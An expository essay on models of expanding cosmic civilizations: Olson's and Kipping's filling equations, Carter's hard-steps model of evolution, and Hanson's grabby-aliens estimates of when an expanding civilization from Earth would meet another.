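### Why a nearly full universe could look empty

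A civilization is visible from Earth if its light has arrived and its frontier has not. Its light has arrived if it started inside a ball whose radius grows at light speed. Its frontier has arrived if it started inside a smaller ball, whose volume is *v*³ times as large when *v* is a fraction of light speed. Earth's galaxy is evidently unfilled, so the smaller ball must contain no starting points. The visible civilizations are those that started in the shell between the two, and their expected number is

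*E* = *X* × (1/*v*³ − 1)

The shell is thick for slow civilizations and very thin for fast ones. Olson (2018), in *Expanding cosmological civilizations on the back of an envelope*, uses this to relate the filled fraction *h* to the chance that at least one civilization is visible:

*P* = 1 − (1 − *h*)^(1/*v*³ − 1)

The rate of origins and its history have both dropped out, so the result holds for any *F*. The formula gives these chances:

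| Filled fraction today | 50% of light speed | 80% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 52% | 10% | 4% | 0.3% |
| 50% | 99% | 48% | 23% | 2% |
| 90% | almost 100% | 89% | 58% | 7% |

If civilizations expand at 99% of light speed, observers on Earth would probably see none of them, even if they had already filled nine tenths of the universe. Olson calls this an "extragalactic Fermi paradox" and considers it the default expectation, because a superintelligence could probably travel fast and α is unlikely to fall in the narrow range where some civilizations are visible.

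Civilizations that expand slowly should be easy to see. If they spread at 10% of light speed, about ten should be visible from Earth even when they fill only 1% of the universe. A natural-looking sky is therefore good evidence against slow neighbours that alter their galaxies, but poor evidence against fast ones.

The absence of visible civilizations is stronger evidence the more thoroughly people have looked for them. The largest search that Olson discusses checked about 100,000 nearby galaxies for waste heat from technology and found none. But in nearly all of Olson's scenarios, the nearest visible civilization is at least 250 million light-years away, and often billions. Olson thinks the search probably does rule out the crowded scenarios in which travel is slow and humanity appears very late.

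Distant civilizations might be easier to find than this suggests, because they would be enormous. *On the visible size and geometry of aggressively expanding civilizations* (Olson, 2015) estimates that the nearest visible one would typically cover between 0.1% and 10% of the sky. With α set to the value that makes humanity's arrival date most probable, the figure is 2.7% if civilizations expand at 10% of light speed and 0.22% if they expand at half of light speed. The smaller figure is still about 450 times the area of the full Moon. Astronomers could look for such regions with a few narrow, very deep surveys in different directions instead of examining every galaxy.

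All of these estimates assume that a civilization visibly changes a galaxy soon after reaching it. A delay makes detection harder. In one scenario from *Homogeneous cosmology*, probes travel at 94% of light speed and 800 million years pass before the changes show. The universe is then 98.8% full today, and filled galaxies are visible from only 2.5% of the remaining empty region. Olson admits these settings are extreme, since 800 million years is a very long time to spend on one galaxy.

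### What is left for a late starter

The same 2014 model gives a rough idea of what an AI starting today might face. In Olson's default scenario, civilizations expand at half the speed of light, and about one new civilization starts per 100 cubic billion light-years of unfilled space every billion years. The universe would be about 88% full by now. A civilization that starts now would end up with 0.31 cubic billion light-years on average, several hundred times the volume of the Virgo supercluster, the group of galaxy clusters that includes the Milky Way. With no rivals, it could have reached about 2,500 cubic billion light-years at that speed. The earliest civilizations would get hundreds of times as much as one that starts now.

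A sphere of 0.31 cubic billion light-years has a radius of about 420 million light-years. At half the speed of light, the frontier would cover that distance in less than a billion years, and first contact would come sooner, on whichever side a neighbour was closest. Olson chose these settings for their convenient timescales, not as a forecast. In a universe this crowded, neighbours would hem in a newcomer after it had taken about one part in 8,000 of what it could otherwise reach.

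Olson's list of possible causes of expansion includes an accident in which a self-improving AI with a crude goal finds no reason to stop at the edge of its solar system or galaxy.

### Kipping's thresholds

Kipping reduces the calculation to three parameters: the rate at which a galaxy produces expanding civilizations, the speed of their frontiers, and the earliest date at which any can start. He assumes the rate is constant after that date. He wants a baseline in the spirit of Hart and Tipler, simple enough that critics cannot dismiss the whole argument by rejecting one of many assumptions.

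Kipping's mathematics is nearly the same as Olson's. Kipping adds a small term for the chance that a galaxy produces its own expanding civilization, which makes the equation correct even when nobody travels. The term is negligible at the speeds considered here. Kipping leaves out Olson's delays, mixed speeds and waste heat, and assumes nothing about how filled galaxies look, only that they stop producing observers like humans.

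The earliest start is the only parameter that astronomy can constrain. Kepler-444, a star about 11.2 billion years old, has five planets smaller than Earth, so rocky planets probably existed when the universe was about 2.8 billion years old. Adding the 4.5 billion years that Earth took to produce a technological species gives a start 7.3 billion years after the Big Bang. Kipping considers this too cautious and prefers a start at 4.5 billion years, because Kepler-444 is unlikely to have the oldest rocky planets and Earth is unlikely to be where a technological species evolved fastest.

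With that earlier start and expansion at 10% of the speed of light, the universe is half full today if one galaxy in a million, or about one star in 100 quadrillion (10¹⁷), has ever produced an expanding civilization. With the later start, it takes one galaxy in 240,000. With the earlier start and expansion near the speed of light, one galaxy in a billion is enough.

An early start is a large part of why a few civilizations can fill the universe. For a half-full universe today, Olson's 2018 formulas require a peak rate of origins about 17 times Kipping's constant rate at the same speed. With Kipping's later start, the gap shrinks to a factor of about three, and most of the remaining gap comes from the gradual rise in Olson's history. Early civilizations matter so much because they have had longer to spread and began when the universe was smaller. An error about when the first ones appeared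 can therefore matter as much as a tenfold error in their number.

Kipping's slow scenario has a more serious weakness if expanding civilizations are visible. If civilizations expanding at 10% of light speed have filled half the universe, Olson's formula gives an expected 690 or so visible from Earth. To reduce that number to one, the rate would have to fall from one galaxy in a million to about one in 700 million. Astronomers have not searched deeply enough to impose that limit with confidence, but they could in principle, and it would be far stricter than the limit from the absence of aliens on Earth. For expansion near light speed, searching the sky would barely tighten Kipping's threshold of one in a billion.

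### A worked example

Kipping also solves the equation for a universe that does not expand, where model time and ordinary time are the same. The integral becomes

*X* = (π/3) × *n* × λ × *u*³ × *T*⁴

Here *n* is the number of galaxies per unit of volume, λ is the number of origins per galaxy per billion years, *u* is the speed of the frontier, and *T* is the time since origins became possible. Three of the four powers of *T* come from the growth of each sphere, and the fourth comes from the growing number of spheres.

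With 0.01 galaxies per cubic megaparsec, 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ origins per galaxy per billion years, and expansion at 10% of light speed (30.7 megaparsecs per billion years), *X* is about 0.000033 × *T*⁴, where *T* is in billions of years. *X* reaches 0.69 after about 12 billion years.

With the same numbers, the universe in the full model is half full after 9.3 billion years, by which time the static universe is only 22% full. The difference arises because, when the universe was 4.5 billion years old, a frontier covered 2.4 times as much comoving distance per year as it would at the same speed today.

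As an illustration only, a galaxy that is still empty after 12 billion years in the static universe has about a 23% chance of being reached by a frontier in the next billion years, because *X* grows by 0.26 in that time and the chance is 1 − e^(−0.26). A civilization that set out from the galaxy at the start of that period, also at 10% of light speed, would have about a 44% chance of meeting another within the billion years, because the two frontiers would be moving toward each other.

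Kipping describes filling as a rapid phase transition, with the half-full universe as its tipping point. Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026), an account of the paper for general readers, compares it to water turning to steam. The comparison suits the effect of the rate of origins. A rate ten times the one that gives a half-full universe today would give one that is 99.9% full, and a factor of ten is small when the plausible rates span many orders of magnitude. But the comparison is misleading about time. In the static example, the universe takes almost nine billion years to go from 10% to 90% full, and nine billion to go from half full to 99.9%. Going from half full to 99.9% would take even longer in the real universe, because its expansion is accelerating.

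The static formula also understates how sensitive the filling date is to the rate. Because of the fourth power, a rate 16 times lower only doubles the time to half-filling. In the real universe, the remaining model time is finite, and Ord puts it at 16.5 billion years. If the full equation is extended over that period, a universe where origins are about 30 times rarer than in Kipping's half-full case never becomes half full. Kipping warns against pushing the model far ahead, because star formation is declining and stars die, but this hardly affects the result, since origins before today account for about four fifths of the eventual total.

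### What the equation leaves open

All these models take the rate at which expanding civilizations arise as an input. Kipping's thresholds show what would follow if one galaxy in a million had produced such a civilization, but they aren't evidence that one in a million has. Kipping and Olson both try to narrow the range of possible rates by reasoning from humanity's own existence, which is evidence from outside the filling equation.

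*Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations* (2021) splits the rate at which expanding civilizations appear into two factors, the rate at which human-stage civilizations appear and the share of them that go on to expand. Only the product of the two affects how full the universe gets. The universe would be equally full if every galaxy had produced one human-stage civilization and one in a million of those had expanded, or if one galaxy in a thousand had produced one and one in a thousand of those had expanded. An AI leaving Earth would meet other expanding civilizations at the same times in both cases, but in the first it would pass far more civilizations that never expanded.

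Readers of Centauri Dreams objected that one-way probes bring no return and might not be possible to build. Both objections affect only the rate used in the equation, not the equation itself. The rate is zero and the universe stays empty if such probes are impossible, and the rate is lower if they are possible but unattractive.

No one knows how much lower the rate might be. A 22-fold increase in the rate is enough to take the universe from 10% full to 90% full today, so it is partly filled only if the rate falls within a narrow range. Assuming civilizations expand at half the speed of light, Olson estimates the chance that the rate α is within a factor of ten of the value that makes the universe 63% full. If every order of magnitude down to 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ is equally likely, the chance is about 0.1%. It rises to between 3% and 10% under a different starting assumption, which allows for uncertainty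 about how many rare conditions intelligent life needs.

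## How often expanding civilizations could arise

Most estimates of how often and when civilizations arise start from an argument the physicist Brandon Carter published in 1983. Carter noticed that humans appeared about 5 billion years into the Sun's lifespan of about 10 billion years. He saw nothing connecting the pace of evolution to how fast a star burns its fuel, so he asked why the two times were so close.

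Carter argued that intelligent life usually takes far longer to evolve than a star lives. Most stars would then die before intelligent life appears on their planets, and where it does appear, it would tend to come late in the planet's habitable life. This makes humanity's late arrival unsurprising and intelligent life very rare. If intelligent life usually evolved much faster than a star ages, humans should have found themselves on a much younger Earth. If it usually took about as long as a star lives, it would be a coincidence that the time humans took to evolve is similar to the Sun's lifetime.

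### The hard-steps model

Carter proposed that evolution had to pass through several hard steps, necessary developments whose expected waiting times are much longer than a planet stays habitable. Suppose a step is equally likely to happen in any year and takes a time *a* on average. If the habitable window *T* is much shorter than *a*, the chance that the step happens in time is about *T*/*a*. For *n* steps, these chances multiply. The steps must also happen in the right order, which is one of *n*! possible orders (*n*! is *n* × (*n* − 1) × … × 1), so the chance of finishing them all is

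*P* ≈ *T*ⁿ / (*n*! × *a*₁ × *a*₂ × … × *a*ₙ)

Doubling the window therefore doubles the chance if there is one hard step, but multiplies it by 64 if there are six.

On planets where all *n* steps succeed within the habitable time *T*, the dates of the steps are spread like *n* points dropped at random on a line of length *T*. The points cut the line into *n* + 1 gaps with an average length of *T*/(*n* + 1), and the last gap is the habitable time left after the final step. Making a step harder reduces the number of planets that succeed, but doesn't change the typical dates on those that do.

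For example, suppose a planet is habitable for 5 billion years and needs two steps, one with an average wait of 100 billion years and one with an average wait of 10 trillion. About one planet in 80,000 completes both. On those planets, each step takes about 1.7 billion years on average, and about 1.7 billion years are left at the end, even though one step is a hundred times harder.

Researchers have used the same model to describe cancer since 1953, as Hanson and colleagues point out. A human cell becomes cancerous only after it acquires several mutations, typically six or seven, each of which would usually take much longer than a lifetime to appear in a given cell. About 40% of people still develop cancer, because a body has some 30 trillion cells and one cancerous cell is enough. The number of cases rises with age as the power law predicts. Researchers can check the model against many cancer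 patients, but they have only Earth as an example when they apply it to intelligent life.

Some complications don't change the form of the rule. If a development happens either immediately or never, it makes success rarer but doesn't change *n*. A slow but reliable process only shortens the time available for the hard steps.

### Counting the steps on Earth

Carter originally estimated one or two hard steps, because he assumed the Earth would stay habitable for about another 5 billion years. Later climate models reduced that to about one billion. As the Sun brightens and warms the Earth, rocks weather faster, which removes carbon dioxide from the air until plants starve. Less remaining time implies more hard steps, and Carter raised his estimate in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007).

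Hanson and colleagues estimate the number of steps, *n*, from two gaps in a habitable window of 5.4 billion years. About 1.1 billion years remain, and setting 5.4/(*n* + 1) equal to 1.1 gives 3.9 steps. Life appeared about 0.4 billion years after the Earth became habitable, which gives 12.5 steps by the same formula, or between 5.7 and 26 given the uncertainty about the date. They use 6 as a middle estimate and treat 3 to 12 as plausible.

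The estimate from life's early appearance works only if the origin of life was itself a hard step. *Earth as a Closed Life-Support System* (2026) explains that an early start does not show this step was easy, because observers can exist only where the early steps left enough time for the later ones.

A single gap is also weak evidence of the number of steps, because gaps vary a lot. With six steps, the average gap in this window is 0.77 billion years, but a given gap would be shorter than 0.4 billion years 37% of the time and longer than 1.1 billion years 25% of the time. Six steps are therefore compatible with both gaps that Hanson and colleagues use.

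More recent climate research suggests fewer steps. *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere* (Graham, Halevy and Abbot, 2024) argues that weathering depends less on temperature than older models assumed. Carbon dioxide would then fall more slowly, and land plants would survive until the heat killed them 1.6 to 1.86 billion years from now. In Carter's model, the expected number of steps is the time taken so far divided by the time left. Dividing 4.4 billion years taken by 1.86 billion left gives about 2.4 steps.

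Other climate modellers have mostly supported the longer lifespan. *Seafloor Weathering and Stochastic Outgassing Unlikely to Significantly Shorten the Future Lifespan* (Zhu, Graham and Abbot, 2025) finds that strong weathering of the seafloor could shorten it, but that more than a billion years probably remain. *Maximum Lifetime of the Vegetative Biosphere* (Haqq-Misra and Wolf, 2026) uses a three-dimensional climate model and finds that plants could last another 1.35 to 1.87 billion years, which corresponds to 2.4 to 3.3 hard steps. If 1.86 billion years remain, six steps are still possible, since a final gap at least that long would occur about 12% of the time, compared with only about 1.5% for twelve steps.

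The Sun's age is also evidence that the number of hard steps, *n*, is low. If many steps are needed, planets of older stars have had a large advantage in producing advanced life, yet the Sun formed when the universe was already 9.2 billion years old. Hanson and colleagues calculate that if planets can stay habitable for more than about 20 billion years and *n* is more than about 4, fewer than a tenth of the stars that have produced advanced life by today should be as young as the Sun. Alternatively, some of the steps may have happened near an older star before life travelled to Earth.

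The power *n* in models of expanding civilizations can be higher than the number of hard steps on Earth. It describes a region such as a galaxy, where new stars keep forming, which tends to raise *n* above the value for a single planet. Hard steps before the Earth formed, or between today and the start of expansion, would raise it further. Hanson and colleagues also find that their simplified treatment of cosmic expansion understates the effective power by roughly a factor of three. So a power of 6 remains reasonable for a galaxy even if the Earth needed only two or three hard steps.

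### How hard the steps were

The dates of the steps are weak evidence of how improbable they were. Graham and colleagues note that even a single hard step could make intelligent life extremely rare. In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) try to estimate how hard the steps were. They consider up to four transitions: the origin of life, complex cells, sexual reproduction and human intelligence.

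They start by assuming that each transition's average waiting time is equally likely to fall in any order of magnitude from a few minutes to 10 billion billion years. They then calculate how well each combination of waiting times fits the fossil record. Because observers exist only on planets where every transition succeeded, they divide the result by the chance that all the transitions happen before the Earth becomes uninhabitable.

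The transitions took hundreds of millions of years or more on Earth, so very short waiting times fit Earth's history badly. Very long waiting times still fit, because planets where intelligence evolved would have similar histories however rare they were. The table shows the results for three transitions: the origin of life, complex cells and intelligence.

| Chance that an Earth-like planet completes all three | Probability before using the dates | Probability after |
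|---|---|---|
| More than 1% | 27% | 0.2% |
| More than one in a trillion | 51% | 6% |
| More than one in 10²⁴ | 84% | 30% |

The observable universe contains roughly 10²⁴ stars. After taking the dates into account, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues estimate a probability of about 70% that intelligent life is so unlikely to arise around any given star that humanity is probably alone even among this many.

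The 70% depends heavily on their starting assumption. The fossil record makes short waiting times unlikely, but it is as consistent with a trillion years as with a billion trillion. Assuming a smaller maximum waiting time would make intelligent life look more common, but the maximum would have to be very low. Even if no transition could take more than about 40 billion years on average, there would be only a 10% probability that more than a tenth of Earth-like planets complete all three. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider such a maximum unreasonable, because some transitions may have needed a very unlikely combination of events.

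The result would change if we found a second, independent origin of life, or evidence that life arose within 5 million years of the Earth becoming habitable. Finding complex cells from 3 billion years ago would not be enough. Adopting the self-indication assumption would also reverse the conclusion, because it gives more weight to hypotheses with more observers.

The argument also assumes that intelligent life elsewhere needs similar transitions. According to a letter in Inference, the astrophysicist Charles Lineweaver seems to accept that humans were unlikely to evolve on Earth by now, but denies that this makes intelligent life rare. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues argue that if there were a much easier route to intelligence, most intelligent beings would have taken it, so humans should expect to find it in their own evolutionary history.

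### Whether humans are early

If several hard steps are needed, most civilizations should arise in the distant future, and humanity seems to have arrived very early. This is because most stars outlast the Sun, and the *T*ⁿ rule strongly favors their planets. A planet that stays habitable for a trillion years has 200 times as long as one that stays habitable for 5 billion, so its chance of producing a civilization is 40,000 times as high with two hard steps and 64 trillion times as high with six.

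Hanson and colleagues estimate how early humanity is by combining the *T*ⁿ rule with a history of star formation and a maximum habitable lifetime for planets. They calculate today's percentile rank, meaning the share of all advanced civilizations that would have appeared by now if none prevented others from arising. Solving their equation with their middle settings for star formation gives these ranks:

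| Longest habitable lifetime | 2 hard steps | 3 hard steps | 6 hard steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion years | 20% | 15% | 9% |
| 20 billion years | 8% | 4% | 0.5% |
| 50 billion years | 2% | 0.3% | 0.003% |

Hanson and colleagues also varied the star formation history and how strongly habitability favours larger stars. The rank is at most 10.6% with six steps and a habitability limit of 10 billion years, 10% with three steps and 15 billion years, and 12.4% with two steps and 20 billion years. If planets can stay habitable for more than a trillion years, the rank is below 1% in nearly every case.

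The abstract of their paper states that more than 99% of advanced life should appear after today unless *n* is below 3 and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years. This is too strong, because with six steps and a habitability limit of 10 billion years the figure is about 91%. Humanity would then be somewhat early, but this would be surprising only if planets can stay habitable for much longer than the Earth. Olson found humanity only slightly early because he counted only planets between 4.5 and 6 billion years old.

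Hanson and colleagues explain humanity's early appearance by proposing that expanding civilizations will soon fill the universe and prevent later ones from arising. But this explanation is unnecessary if long-lived stars rarely have habitable planets, or if the steps leading to advanced life were never hard.

### Whether small stars can have inhabited planets

Red dwarfs, the smallest and most common stars, can last for trillions of years. A planet must orbit close to one to stay warm, so it may be tidally locked, with one side always facing the star. Flares and an early runaway greenhouse effect could strip away its air or water, and it may receive too little ultraviolet light for the chemistry that starts life. *Multiverse Predictions for Habitability* (2019) notes that under the hard-steps model, humans would be unlikely to find themselves near a yellow star like the Sun unless tidally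 locked planets are uninhabitable.

Hanson and colleagues doubt that these problems rule out small stars. They argue that the problems would stop life from following Earth's path but might not stop it from following another. Many planets, for example, seem to be covered by oceans, where most of these problems would matter much less. They also find that small stars must be almost completely unsuitable, rather than just less suitable than large ones, to remove the puzzle.

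Snyder-Beattie and colleagues estimate that if red dwarf planets were as suitable for intelligent life as the Earth, their longer lifetimes would make them between 10,000 and 10 billion times as likely to produce it, depending on how many evolutionary transitions it requires. Since humans orbit a different kind of star, they infer that red dwarf planets are at least 10,000 times less suitable. They describe the habitability of these planets as an open question and expect climate models to help settle it.

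Their prediction rests on where humans live, so it is not independent evidence that red dwarf planets are barren. A deadline would also explain much of why we don't live around a red dwarf. So far, red dwarf planets have had no more time for life to develop than planets of the same age around other stars. Their advantage is that their stars will last longer, and they would lose it if expanding civilizations filled the universe first.

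Excluding red dwarfs might not solve the puzzle either. *Multiverse Predictions for Habitability* cites an analysis that combined hard steps with stellar activity and found life most likely around orange dwarfs, which are a little smaller than the Sun. Many of them last more than 20 billion years. If their planets stay habitable that long and six hard steps are needed, humanity is still among the first 0.5% of civilizations.

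### Whether the steps were hard at all

*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) argues that there may have been no hard steps. It examines the five most popular candidates: the origin of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and humans. These are thought to have been improbable mainly because each seems to have happened only once.

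Mills and colleagues explain how an easy evolutionary step could look as if it happened only once. Other lineages may have made the same step and died out without leaving a trace. The amoeba *Paulinella*, for example, acquired its own photosynthetic machinery about 100 million years ago, long after the ancestor of algae and plants did. Only three such species are known, and if they had died out over 500 million years ago, scientists would almost certainly have missed this second case. Alternatively, the first lineage to make a step may have left no room for others, or changed the environment so that the step could not happen again. Photosynthesis, for instance, added oxygen to the air and ended the conditions in which life began.

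They also suggest that a shortage of oxygen could have delayed humanity's arrival. Carter rejected fast evolution because he could think of no reason for a long delay. The air contained almost no oxygen until 2.4 to 2.2 billion years ago, and oxygen settled near its present level only about 400 million years ago. Judging by the highest permanent settlements, humans need more than half of today's level, and open fires need about 88% of it. The Earth has therefore been reliably suitable for humans for only the last 9% of its history.

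Oxygen explains the timing of some evolutionary steps better than others. Complex cells and animals need it, though how much animals needed is disputed. The origin of life and the first oxygen-producing photosynthesis must have happened without it, so Mills and colleagues suggest those steps had to wait for other changes, such as the formation of oceans or the cooling of the seas.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had already tested a version of the oxygen argument. They assumed that land vertebrates could not evolve until oxygen was high enough, and that intelligence could not evolve until land vertebrates existed. This made faster evolution more plausible, but the odds still had a more than 60% probability of being below one in a trillion. This result has the same weakness as their main one, because the starting assumption allows extremely long waiting times and the dates can't rule them out.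 The test therefore shows that the steps could have been hard even though oxygen rose late, but not that they were hard.

They also object that an alternative to hard steps must explain why complex cells and other earlier developments took so long, as well as why intelligence did. Mills and colleagues answer this in principle by proposing that each step had its own environmental window, but the evidence is much better for humans than for the earlier steps.

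The spacing of the five candidates slightly supports Mills and colleagues, although they count its regularity in favour of hard steps. The gaps average 0.84 billion years, and the longest is only two to three times the shortest. The hard-steps model predicts equal gaps only on average, and four random gaps would be within a factor of three of one another only about one time in ten. A steady environmental process could produce more regular spacing. However, the dates are uncertain, and the candidates may have been chosen partly because they fit.

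Mills and colleagues argue that once photosynthesis had begun, the rise of oxygen was probably only a matter of time. They do not claim to have disproved the hard-steps model, since if the rise of oxygen was unlikely, the hard steps would be geological instead of biological. Telescopes could test their argument. If it is right, oxygen-rich air should be common on older Earth-like planets, and so should signs of technology.

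Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, take account of this reassessment but still argue that two steps are intrinsically hard: the genetic code and symbolic language. Cells read their genes with machinery that those genes encode, so neither the code nor the machinery is much use without the other. They conjecture that evolution can reach such an arrangement only by a narrow path, and that language posed a similar problem. Their two steps closely match the ones Carter proposed in 1983, and a count of two also fits the longer estimates of the Earth's remaining habitable time.

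### What each view implies for the number of rivals

The number of hard steps affects when civilizations arise much more than how many there are. If a galaxy's chance of having produced a civilization grows as the sixth power of time, it will double in the next 1.7 billion years, compared with 5.7 billion years if it grows as the square. For the same number of origins so far, a higher power means more of them are recent. An AI leaving Earth now would then have more rivals that started at about the same time and fewer with a head start of billions of years.

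The harder the evolutionary steps were, the fewer stars produce expanding civilizations. By Kipping's thresholds, the universe would be half full today if one star in 10¹⁷ produced a civilization expanding at 10% of light speed, or if about one in 10²⁰ produced one expanding near light speed. The three-transition estimate by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues puts about 24% of the probability between one in 10¹² and one in 10²⁴, a range that includes both thresholds. Most of the rest falls below one in 10²⁴, where an AI from Earth would probably never meet another civilization.

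If Mills and colleagues are right, civilizations at the human level could be common. *Constraining the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilization in the Galaxy* (2026) even assumes that one arises on every Earth-like habitable planet. But few of them can have expanded, or they would probably not have left the Earth alone. Whatever stopped almost all of them from expanding might also stop an AI from Earth.

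Whether small stars have inhabited planets matters less for predicting a meeting with another civilization than for explaining why humanity arose so early. If red dwarfs are barren, there are far fewer places where rivals could already have arisen, but the number that arise over the next few trillion years would fall much more. Those later civilizations could hardly affect an AI that leaves now, because by then other groups of galaxies will be out of reach.

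## The grabby-aliens model and its dates for a first meeting

The filling equation depends on the rate of origins, which the evidence from evolution leaves uncertain by many powers of ten. In their 2021 model, Hanson and colleagues instead assume that humanity has appeared at a typical date for a grabby civilization to begin, and work out how common such civilizations must be for that to be true. From this, they estimate how many years it would take a civilization from Earth to meet another.

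### Assumptions and parameters

Grabby civilizations all expand at the same constant speed and keep their territory unless another grabby civilization displaces them. In a region that nobody has taken, the chance that a grabby civilization has arisen by time *t* after the Big Bang is

(*t*/*k*)ⁿ

The model has three parameters: the expansion speed, the power *n*, and the time constant *k*, which is larger when grabby civilizations are rarer. Hanson and colleagues infer the speed from the natural-looking sky, *n* from the history of life on Earth, and *k* from today's date. They think each estimate is accurate to within about a factor of four.

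Their middle value for *n* is 6. The power law comes from the hard-steps model, which Mills and colleagues dispute. Kipping thinks that relying on the hard-steps model has reduced the impact of the grabby-aliens model.

The model doesn't cover what happens after two frontiers meet, when the civilizations might fight or agree on a border. The estimates of how much space each civilization ends up with assume that both stop expanding where they meet, but the meeting dates don't depend on that assumption.

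### The deadline

In the grabby-aliens model, new civilizations stop appearing once expanding civilizations have filled the universe. None can then arise around small stars trillions of years from now, so humanity no longer looks unusually early.

Because the chance of an origin rises steeply with time, most grabby civilizations begin not long before the universe fills up. The video channel Rational Animations cites an example from the paper's graphs in which the power is 3 and almost 80% of these civilizations have begun by the time the universe is 20 billion years old. A civilization that appears when the universe is 13.8 billion years old is not unusual in that case.

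The deadline applies to every kind of planet and every route to intelligence, so the explanation does not depend on red dwarf planets being barren.

However, the date of humanity's appearance can't confirm the model, because the model uses that date to set *k*. It uses the other two observations to set its other parameters, so no observations are left to test it. The argument for the model is that humanity's early arrival needs an explanation, and that a deadline explains it better than the alternatives do. This argument is good only if long-lived stars often have habitable planets.

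### The simulation, step by step

The simulation runs in model time. To convert between model time and years, Hanson and colleagues assume that the universe grows as the two-thirds power of its age. Its age in years is then proportional to the cube of model time, so a chance that rises as *t*ⁿ in years rises as the power 3*n* in model time. The procedure is:

1. Choose a power *n* and scatter 100 million candidate origins at random through a box. Treat opposite faces of the box as joined, so that it has no edges.
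2. Give each candidate a random date between 0 and 1 in model time, with a chance of τ³ⁿ that the date is earlier than τ. If *n* is 6, about 85% of the candidates get a date in the last tenth of the period.
3. Go through the candidates from earliest to latest, and delete any whose location an earlier surviving civilization has already reached.
4. Rescale all times and distances so that the median date of the surviving origins is 1.
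5. Pick one survivor to stand for humanity, and set the conversion to years so that its origin falls today, 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang.
6. Find the date when the first frontier from another survivor would reach that civilization's home. Halfway in model time between its own origin and that arrival, the two frontiers meet. Convert this date to years.

Repeating the last two steps for every survivor gives a range of possible meeting times. Each survivor counts equally, so humanity is as likely to rank 18% of the way through the list of origin dates as 72%. This random-rank assumption allows the simulation's dates to be converted into years.

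For a power of 6, the filling equation implies that only about 1,800 of the 100 million candidates survive the third step.

The speed of expansion doesn't affect the pattern of dates. Halving the speed also halves the distances between civilizations, so their frontiers take just as long to meet. One set of simulations for each power is therefore enough. Speed does matter when the model includes what each civilization can see.

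Hanson first tried the method in a spreadsheet, which he describes in the blog post *How Far To Grabby Aliens?*. He placed 1,000 candidates along a line instead of a three-dimensional box. The median time to a meeting was about 1.0 billion years, and a tenth of the meetings came within about 250 million years. He expected the average time to be about half as long in three dimensions.

### One meeting worked through

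Suppose that today is 1 in model time, that a civilization from Earth starts expanding now, and that a rival's frontier would reach Earth at 1.04 if nothing stood in its way. Both frontiers move at the same speed, so they meet halfway between these dates, at 1.02. Cubing model time converts it to the age of the universe relative to today, and 1.02 cubed is 1.061. The universe will therefore be 6.1% older when they meet, about 840 million years from now. If nobody left Earth, the rival would arrive in about 1.7 billion years.

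A rival that fits these numbers could have started expanding about 800 million years ago, 1.2 billion light-years away, at half the speed of light. Its first light would reach Earth about 420 million years from now, but travellers on Earth's frontier would see it after about 280 million years. An AI expanding from Earth would therefore have more than 500 million years of warning before the frontiers met, but almost no warning if both frontiers moved at close to the speed of light.

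### What the empty sky implies about speed

Hanson and colleagues find that most visible grabby civilizations would look far larger than the full Moon, so they would be easy to notice. In their model, grabby civilizations already hold a third to a half of the universe, on average, when a new one begins. This raises the question of why humans see none.

They answer that the civilizations expand very fast. As in Olson's models, the light of a fast civilization is only slightly ahead of its frontier, so most of the civilizations that could be visible from Earth would already have reached it, and humans would not be here to see them. In *Once we can see them, it's too late*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes a tiny window of time in which a search for them could succeed.

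Combining the filling equation with the *t*ⁿ rule gives a simple formula for how many grabby civilizations begin under an empty sky. If they expand at a fraction *v* of the speed of light, the share that see no others is

*v*^(3*n*/(*n*+1))

| Expansion speed | Share that begin under an empty sky (power 6) |
|---|---|
| 10% of light speed | 0.3% |
| One third | 6% |
| 50% | 17% |
| 75% | 48% |
| 90% | 76% |

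An empty sky is therefore strong evidence against speeds below about a third of the speed of light. The power matters much less than the speed. Raising it from 6 to 12 would lower the share at one third of light speed from 6% to about 5%.

The probability of each speed depends both on these percentages and on how plausible that speed was to begin with. If civilizations could not expand faster than 15% of the speed of light, fewer than 1% of grabby civilizations would begin under an empty sky. Someone confident of such a limit should take the empty sky as evidence against the model rather than for faster expansion. Rational Animations makes a similar point and suggests that such a person might doubt that expanding civilizations visibly change their surroundings.

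The astronomer Avi Loeb objects that traveling near the speed of light would take unrealistic amounts of energy and shielding. Hanson replies in *Kipping on Grabby Aliens* that promising designs already exist for 15% of light speed, and that the aliens would have had millions to billions of years to improve on them. He adds that he inferred the high speed from data rather than assuming it. That inference holds only if visible grabby civilizations exist in roughly the numbers the model requires.

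Kipping complained in a video that no experiment could disprove the claim that aliens expand at close to light speed. Hanson responds that people will learn how fast they can travel, first from engineering studies and later by doing it. This could show whether such speeds are possible, but not whether aliens actually reach them.

The inference about speed also fails if grabby civilizations change their regions too subtly for astronomers to have noticed. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* accepts that the model limits how common expanding civilizations are, but rejects its assumption that they are highly visible. Hanson and colleagues allow that the changes could be subtle. In that case they would expect many slower civilizations to be in view, and they suggest searching the sky for faint circular borders around those civilizations' territory.

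### How soon the frontiers would meet

In the published version of their paper, Hanson and colleagues estimate that grabby civilizations now control 40% to 50% of the universe, that each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and that a civilization from Earth could meet another in about 200 million to 2 billion years.

The galaxy counts include many small galaxies, so the average galaxy counted has about 100 million stars, a thousandth as many as the Milky Way. At the galaxy density used for these counts, the smaller territory would be a sphere about 230 million light-years in radius, and the larger one about 1.5 billion light-years.

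They also give detailed results for two scenarios. Each percentile is the share of grabby civilizations that meet another within the stated time after they begin.

| | Power 6, half of light speed | Power 12, three quarters of light speed |
|---|---|---|
| Middle half of origin dates | 15.3 to 21.2 billion years after the Big Bang | 13.5 to 16.0 billion years after the Big Bang |
| Time until meeting, 1% | 19 million years | 6 million years |
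| Time until meeting, 25% | 490 million years | 190 million years |
| Time until meeting, 75% | 2.2 billion years | 880 million years |

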